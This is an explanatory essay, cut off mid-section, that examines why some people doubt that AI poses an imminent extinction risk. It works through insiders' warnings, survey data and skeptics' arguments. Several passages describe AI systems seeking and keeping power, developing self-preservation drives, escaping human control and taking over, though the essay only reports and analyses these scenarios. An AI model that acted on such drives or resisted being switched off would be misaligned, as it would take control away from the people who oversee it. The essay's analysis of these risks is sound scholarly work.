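# Why some people reject the claim that AI is an imminent danger to their families, and how to read the disagreement

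## What is claimed, and what it means to reject it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers have written about it since the 2000s. In 2026, several people who build AI systems, or used to, put the risk within the decade, within three years, or possibly within one. The imminent-danger claim is that AI has a substantial chance of killing people now alive, including the listener's family, within a few years.

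Many people do not believe that AI is an imminent danger. Here, a skeptic is someone who rejects this claim or gives it a very low probability, whatever they think of AI's other harms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a clear example. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030. The concerned are people who give an AI-caused existential catastrophe a substantial probability, whatever the date, so one person can be both a skeptic and concerned.

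### The warning in its proponents' words

The shortest version of the claim is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its signatories hold, in one sentence, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no date or probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 could consistently sign it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of a threat from future AI systems in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

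Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon put a date on the claim, writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he charged that OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them and raced anyway, on the theory that any rival would be less careful. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would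 have vested.

Coxon's most famous line reports what other people believe "could" happen. Two colleagues went further in replies that Axios collected in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years". Neither was referring to the chatbots available then. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low and fears a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. So Axios told its readers that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level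 threat.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the odds at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon after, and told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

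That last remark is the most relevant to the listener's family, but it is weaker than it sounds. It ranks causes of death over a whole lifetime, so it has no date, and even the most likely cause can have a probability well below one half. The figures that do have dates are for takeover. A few days later, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down.

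### The main route, and where it can break

The argument behind these warnings is roughly this. Companies are building AI that plans and acts, and they may soon have systems that outdo people at nearly everything, including AI research, so that each generation speeds up the next. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system want what its makers want. Training rewards answers that score well, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Hinton's point in Toronto that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. A capable system with the wrong goals would then have a reason to gain power and keep it, since power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to stay. Once people can no longer stop the system,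 it might kill them because they are in its way, or as a side effect of something else it does. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, ranks an engineered plague as the most plausible means, ahead of a nuclear war that AI sets off.

For the imminent-danger claim to be true by this route, five things have to hold:

1. AI powerful enough to overpower humanity is possible.
2. It comes soon.
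3. It escapes human control.
4. The result is mass death.
5. The deaths reach the listener's own family.

A person can deny any one of these and accept the rest. Other authors divide the argument differently. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do, and classifies the ways either could fail. Carlsmith uses six, all with a deadline of 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) it is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects; (5) this power-seeking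 grows until humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's six premises don't mention death. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and people might live on for generations after that. So a reader can accept all six premises and still deny that mass death would follow. Christiano also distinguishes catastrophe from mass death. He said a takeover would more or less end human self-determination even if nobody died.

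Someone who denies that humans will lose control of AI rejects the main way it could endanger people, but not the others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes AI with goals opposed to human interests, the more prominent worry in the literature, from accidents and misuse, such as people using AI to create a lethal pathogen. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch (2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by whether someone intended the killing and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, an individual, or the AI itself. Counting unintended killing as one pathway, there are five, and the AI intends to kill in only one.

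If AI kills everyone, one's own family dies too, but if it kills fewer people, the family might survive. Christiano said "many" in Toronto, and in September he said "most", qualified by "could", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Suppose a takeover has even odds and would kill half of humanity at random. Any one person would then have a 25% chance of dying in it, which is frightening but half the probability of the takeover itself.

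The parts come in sequence, so their probabilities multiply, with each probability assuming that the earlier parts hold. Someone who gives every part 80% should give the whole 33%, and someone who gives each part 60% should give it 8%. A person can therefore consistently think that each part is more likely than not and that the conclusion is unlikely. This product covers only one route, though, and deaths from misuse would add to the risk. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and got about 5%. He called the estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it above 10%.

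The list also helps to locate a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Two skeptics who agree on little else might both reject the claim, one because they think powerful AI is fifty years away, the other because they expect it next year but think engineers will keep it under control. News of faster progress should make the first skeptic less confident but shouldn't affect the second.

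### Disbelief and its neighbors

People who do not act on the warning are in several different states of mind, and only some of them reject it.

The simplest form of rejection is disbelief, which means thinking the claim is false, as Marcus does. Someone can disbelieve the claim without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. Goedecke has followed these arguments for his entire adult life, thinks the people who worry are sincere, and grants that the behavior of current AI agents seems to bear out some of their early worries. He is conflicted, but he still finds the conclusion "too silly to credit", and he thinks a strong intuition should outweigh a convincing-sounding argument.

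People can give the claim the same low probability and still disagree about how to respond to it. Carlsmith called the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 "disturbingly substantive" when he put it at 5%. Another person could accept that estimate and take it as a reason to think about other things.

A person can also suspend judgment and decline to give any figure. The Axios journalists came close to this when they called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though they also thought members of Congress should hear them. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this attitude toward forecasts decades out, but he replies that people who care about the future bet on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast.

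Lack of interest is easy to mistake for either of these. A person who has never thought about the matter has no opinion to explain, but may well give one if a pollster asks.

The oddest position is to believe in the danger without being alarmed by it. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, notes that in the same survey 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The blogger finds the combination puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that the question, as the post words it, has no deadline, so a person could expect AI to destroy humanity in some later century and not be alarmed now.

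### Same probability, different dates

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It means little without a date and a definition of the outcome. (Goedecke, for one, glosses it more narrowly, as the chance that AI kills everyone.)

Two people can agree on P(doom) but disagree about whether the danger is imminent. For example, at the end of 2026, Ana and Ben might both put P(doom) by 2100 at 20%. If Ana assumes a constant yearly risk *r* over those 74 years, then (1 − *r*)^74 = 0.8, so *r* is about 0.3% and the chance of catastrophe in the next three years is 1 − 0.8^(3/74), or about 0.9%. Ben puts half of his 20% into those three years, which gives 10%, about eleven times as much. Ana is concerned about AI, but she is also skeptical that the danger is imminent.

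If 2029 ends without a catastrophe and neither has learned anything else, Ana's figure for 2100 barely moves, from 20% to a little over 19%. Ben's drops from 20% to about 11%, because half of his risk lay in years that are now over (10 points remain, out of the 90 that are still possible). Ben was more frightened than Ana in 2026, but in 2030 he is calmer than she is. The quiet years wouldn't prove his estimate wrong, because he had given them a 90% chance of passing without a catastrophe.

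Real estimates differ in the same way, and in the outcome as well.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026, in Axios | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026, in Patel | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026, in Wells | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Within three years | About 50% |

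Three of the four figures are near 10%, but they cover different periods. If each is treated as exactly 10% and spread evenly over its period, Carlsmith's comes to 0.2% a year, Hubinger's to 1%, and Christiano's, which covers a single year, to 10%. A skeptic who dismisses "the people who say 10%" therefore has not specified which claim they reject.

### Reading a disagreement

Someone who hears Christiano and Marcus contradict each other can try to settle the question by studying how fast AI is improving, whether training can give a system the right goals, and what a system with the wrong goals could do outside a data center. Or they can try to understand the disagreement by finding out which part of the claim each man denies, what date he has in mind, what he knows, and what he stands to gain or lose.

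*Why They Disagree* (2025) is an example of the second kind of work. It breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of cause and effect and counts the speakers who use each one. Four speakers describe AI that escapes control, turns hostile as in the Terminator films, and destroys humanity. Others reason that AI minds are too alien for people to understand, which lets AI dominate or harm them. A tally like that can show that people on the same side hold their view for unrelated reasons, but not whether any of the chains is sound.

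Explaining why someone rejects the claim is different from judging whether it is true, because a person can have good or bad reasons for a belief whether or not it is true. For example, an engineer might reject the imminent-danger claim because accepting it would mean leaving a well-paid job. This is motivated reasoning, which is steered partly by what a person wants to conclude. Learning of the engineer's motive would not help anyone judge whether AI can escape control. The same holds for a campaigner whose career depends on the danger being real.

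Most listeners, however, cannot check the technical steps themselves, so they have to rely on other people's judgment. How much they should rely on it depends on how those people reached it. Philosophers call information about how well someone has judged the evidence "higher-order evidence". The engineer's motive is a reason to give less weight to the mere fact that the engineer is unworried, but any argument the engineer offers still has to be answered on its merits.

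## Reasons for doubt given in surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Few pollsters ask people who are not worried about AI to explain why. The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities did so in 2023 for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The statement is a one-sentence warning about extinction issued by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and why.

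Of these, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes and a second checked the sorting. An explanation could fall under several themes. The researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote, so someone who called AI "nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that it could cause extinction. The right-hand column below shows which of the five steps behind the imminent-danger claim, if any, each theme contradicts.

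| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Step it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The conclusion, with no step named |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | It comes soon |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | It escapes control |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Usually none |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | Powerful AI is possible, or will come soon |
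| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | AI could overpower humanity |

The most common reason was that other problems should come first. Many respondents wanted governments to deal with climate change before AI, for example, and a person can want that while believing that AI might kill everyone. The wording of the statement encouraged this kind of answer because it puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Some of them may well support action on AI. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), while older respondents were somewhat more likely to deny outright that AI would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities had not planned these age comparisons in advance and wanted larger samples to confirm them.

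The "not yet" answers come closest to denying that the danger is imminent. One respondent could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably, and concluded that the danger was a long way off. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Many seemed to think that if AI cannot cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. That conclusion requires a further assumption, for example that AI won't become capable of it soon, or that people will have time to react when it does. The answers also depend on what AI could do in 2023. Someone who wrote then that AI might reach a worrying level "in a few years" could give a different answer today without contradicting themselves.

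Most of those who mentioned control thought a program can do only what people program it to do. Fewer expected regulation to work. One person asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer, and admitted not fully understanding AI.

The respondents who disagreed were young, with a median age of 30, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population, so the rough order of the reasons is more informative than the exact percentages. The statement gives no date, so a person could agree with it and still doubt that the danger is imminent. The study misses these skeptics' reasons because the researchers coded only the explanations of people who disagreed.

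### What a stated reason is evidence of

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the reasons for their own answers. For example, a man who has found the idea of extinction by AI absurd ever since he first heard it might explain on a survey that humans can always switch AI off. He may sincerely believe this explanation even if it had nothing to do with how he came to his view, which psychologists call post hoc rationalization. Other people have several reasons, any of which would be enough, so they would keep their view if someone refuted the one they wrote down.

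To test whether a stated reason is a crux, a researcher would have to change the person's belief about it and see whether their conclusion changes too. If the man became worried after learning that an AI system could copy itself to other computers, then being able to unplug it did matter to his conclusion. Rethink Priorities suggested experiments of this kind, but a survey that asks people for an explanation only once cannot test this.

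The explanations are still good evidence of which objections come to mind first, and they show that many people who rejected the statement were ranking AI against other dangers, not disputing the argument that it is dangerous. They are weak evidence that doubters reason worse than other people. The researchers also looked, less formally, at explanations from people who agreed with the statement, and many had only repeated that AI was risky.

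### What the public worries about more

In other surveys, people say which dangers on a list they fear. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes one that Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran in October 2025. In it, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and the loss of jobs. Superintelligence ranked 13th, above only low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots, and the possibility that AI systems suffer.

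Although superintelligence ranked thirteenth, its average rating was still above 2, which meant "somewhat concerned". The differences between neighboring ranks were often too small to be reliable. People who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the others. All the pairs of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, though some of this may come from people who give high ratings whatever the question. This sample therefore doesn't support the common idea that people reject the extinction warning because nearer harms, such as deepfakes, have used up their worry.

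Clearer Thinking also asked about AI's effects on people's own lives and on society. High concern was more common for society (55%) than for their own lives (35%). While 43% of respondents were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. The questions covered AI's effects in general, so some respondents might have been less concerned for themselves because their jobs were secure. Still, many people apparently think AI will mostly harm others, which is hard to reconcile with believing it may soon kill everyone.

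Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, includes a more direct comparison. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of American adults chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

Many of the 52% also worry about human survival. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it, and only 25% were not. Since 52% and 73% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of all respondents must have given both answers. The two answers don't conflict, and the 52% are not necessarily skeptics about rogue AI. Someone who expects terrorists to design a plague with AI's help belongs in the 52%, and could fully accept that AI is an imminent danger. Such a person may doubt only the route that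 the claim's best-known proponents emphasize, in which the AI itself turns on people.

### What researchers worry about most

AI researchers also tend to name misuse first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on a survey that their group at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The group emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers and analyzed 4,260 completed questionnaires. An open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 answers, of which 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Existential risk was the main worry of 3.4%, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them.

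Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that the survey "suggests not". Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, grants that the 3% figure for existential risk leaves out a larger group who worry about controlling advanced AI. The researchers counted those answers separately, under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent under safety wrote that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can do) was approaching "but we are not ready". With existential risk included, these categories total at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could count under up to three headings.

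Even so, 12% is a small minority. The bigger problem with the conclusion is that the question asked for only one worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of mass unemployment at 60% might reasonably name jobs. That 5% would be typical in surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that asks for probabilities. Its *FAQ* reports that the 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (10% in one version of the question). Most AI researchers can therefore have a bigger worry than extinction while at least half of them give such an outcome a chance of 5% or more, which they would find alarming as the chance of a plane crashing.

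Critics of each survey think it attracted the wrong people or asked the wrong questions. AI Impacts contrasts its response rate of 15% with 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for theirs, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people they analyzed are about 4% of those they emailed. They concede that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative. AI Impacts paid its respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation, so that worried researchers would have no more reason than others to accept.

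The complaints against AI Impacts are mostly about framing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part because some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Researchers who doubt that assumption can't express their doubt when answering such questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

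In the London data, Dietterich's doubt is linked to what respondents worry about most. 51% of them agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Part of the doubt among researchers therefore seems to concern the first step in the argument, whether sufficiently powerful AI is coming at all. This can't be the whole explanation, since about 95% of those who expect AGI still named a different main worry.

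A more recent study suggests that experts who rank other dangers higher may still be concerned about all of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons, and can then revise their ratings. Each expert picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts) and power centralization (23.5%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice got only about twice that.

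The same panel gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a banking failure might cause such losses without killing anyone. An expert could therefore accept the 21.5% estimate and still reject the claim that AI is an imminent danger to their family.

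Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People who fear for jobs or democracy could also support that policy.

### The controllable tool and the uncontrollable agent

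*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) measured how many experts share objections that other experts had already made, whereas the studies above let people answer freely or asked them to rank dangers. Field used the language model Claude to help extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts. Field then turned the top nine into statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

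Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which he did the study. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

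| Statement (some shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
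| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
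| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers stand out in almost every row, but there were very few of them. Each of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals, which suggests that only seven people rated the statements. The industry averages fit a group of fourteen. If one safety researcher had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average for that statement would have risen by more than half a point.

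No skeptical statement got majority agreement. The most popular, that people generally overstate the risks, got 43%, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. The two views are compatible because a person who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe can want researchers to work on it and also think that anyone who says 50% is exaggerating. The survey's term "catastrophic risks" was not limited to extinction, so some of the 77% may have had a cyberattack in mind.

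Field also found that experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals tended to think that people could turn them off and that the risks were overstated, a view Field calls "AI as controllable tool." Other experts expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned, which Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent." The first group wanted AGI sooner than the second, whose members were more cautious and more likely to be safety researchers.

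Field describes the clusters as two distinct worldviews. The correlations show that certain beliefs tend to accompany each other, but they don't show that experts divide into two camps, and the fifth or more who agreed with both statements about catastrophe would be hard to place in either. The clusters do point to a plausible crux, though. If future AI has no aims of its own, then it has no reason to resist when someone turns it off, and the argument for loss of control fails. (The danger from people who misuse a tool remains.)

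Some of the disagreement may arise because people have different AI systems in mind. One expert wrote, in answer to an open question, that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Both could be right, because later systems may differ from today's models.

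### Whether doubters know the arguments

Field found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. He asked experts how well they knew four AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" the term, which understates the experts' familiarity.) Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

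The evidence linking unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts to low concern is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field calls the link strong in his conclusion, but a correlation of this size is not strong. He also reports that 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people were familiar with that term, so the 15% represents about four people. Safety researchers could account for a good part of the gap, since they learn the vocabulary at work and nearly all of them rejected the statement about turning AI off.

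Familiarity with a term is also an imperfect measure of familiarity with the argument. Instrumental convergence implies that advanced AI will probably try to preserve itself, and 51% of the experts expected drives of that kind to emerge. Since 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% must have accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing what it is called.

Even if the correlation is real, a survey that questions people only once can't show what causes it. Ignorance of the arguments might lead to doubt, as Field suggests. Doubt might also lead to ignorance, because a researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to read about how to control it. Or worried people might go into AI safety and learn the terms there.

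In at least one larger survey, unfamiliarity with the question was not linked to greater doubt. AI Impacts asked its respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. AI Impacts cites this to show that worried volunteers did not inflate its results, but it also counts against the idea that researchers are calm because they have never considered the matter. This evidence isn't decisive, because a median can stay the same while the extremes shift, and someone who has hardly thought about the question may write 5% to mean "unlikely".

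Clearer Thinking also found no relation among the public between people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI and their concern about it (the correlation was −0.06, which could easily be due to chance), although only ten of the 403 respondents called themselves experts.

Two surveys tested the arguments more directly by giving them to people and measuring their concern. Field had each expert read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Clearer Thinking gave half of its sample long descriptions of the 16 problems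 and the other half a sentence on each. The long versions raised average concern by 0.14 on the five-point scale, which could also be due to chance.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an hour-long Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates of the risk by 12 percentage points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Hearing the case from one of its best-known advocates can therefore make newcomers more worried, at least immediately afterwards.

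Before the talk, newcomers and experts in that audience gave similar estimates. This again fails to support the idea that ignorance leads to doubt, but the audience was a poor test of it. The median estimate was already around 50%, and people who knew nothing about the subject and thought it silly presumably did not attend.

Skeptics could use another of Field's findings in the same way. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, and the safety researchers in particular knew less about difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a way of modeling how many uncertain quantities depend on each other. A skeptic might conclude that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Field's explanation is that the concerned participants are thinking about future superintelligent systems and have less need to know the details of present ones. That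 is reasonable, and it is equally reasonable to think that a computer-vision researcher has never heard of instrumental convergence because their work doesn't require it.

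## The arguments skeptics publish, and where they part from the concerned

Skeptics who write or speak about AI for a living usually give fuller reasons than the people in those surveys, and the concerned have answered most of their arguments. Some of these arguments deny a step in the imminent-danger claim, such as that powerful AI will come soon or that it will escape human control. Others object instead to the quality of the evidence, or to focusing on extinction at the expense of other problems.

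### Superhuman AI is not close

The argument about timing is short:

1. AI could kill most people within a few years only if systems far more capable than today's appear within a few years.
2. Current research is not on course to produce them that soon.
3. Therefore the danger is not imminent.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found ten guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast who reasoned roughly like this. Marcus accepts part of the argument, writing in his reply to Coxon that machines are not superintelligent yet, though they presumably will be eventually. The first premise holds only if the danger comes from AI acting on its own, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would not need a superhuman system.

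People who are concerned reply that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the subject, cite the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. They were "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades. Go is a favorable example, though, because the rules make clear who has won and a program can play itself millions of times.

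The second premise was harder to defend at the end of 2026 than when most of Fridman's guests spoke. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks how long skilled people need for the software tasks that the best systems complete half the time. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Over two years, the tasks would become about 11 times longer if their length doubled every seven months, and about 116 times longer if it doubled every three and a half. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

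That month METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A few days later the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved the group's predictions earlier. All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast and METR's estimate are not independent findings.

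According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, so the report is evidence against acceleration at one company, not that progress had stalled. A month later, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

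Skeptics can still defend a narrower version of the second premise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, and tests can check much of what programmers write, but nothing similar can check whether a research question was worth asking. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, which is for well-specified tasks. Someone can accept all the progress of 2026 and still doubt that AI will soon be good at the long, messy work that taking over the world would presumably involve.

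All of this evidence is about capability. It helps us estimate whether powerful AI will come soon, but helps little in estimating whether such AI would escape control or kill anyone. How far it should move a skeptic therefore depends on which of these they doubt. Suppose Clara gave powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving within a few years and, if it arrived, a 30% chance of escaping control and killing most people, for a total of 3%. If the news of 2026 raises her first figure to 60%, her total rises to 18%. Suppose David already put the first figure at 60%, but the second at only 1%. Raising his first figure to 90% moves his total from 0.6% to 0.9%.

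But if David gave the rest only 1% because he thought engineers would have plenty of time to make AI safe, faster progress is a reason to raise that figure too.

### Nobody would give AI a motive

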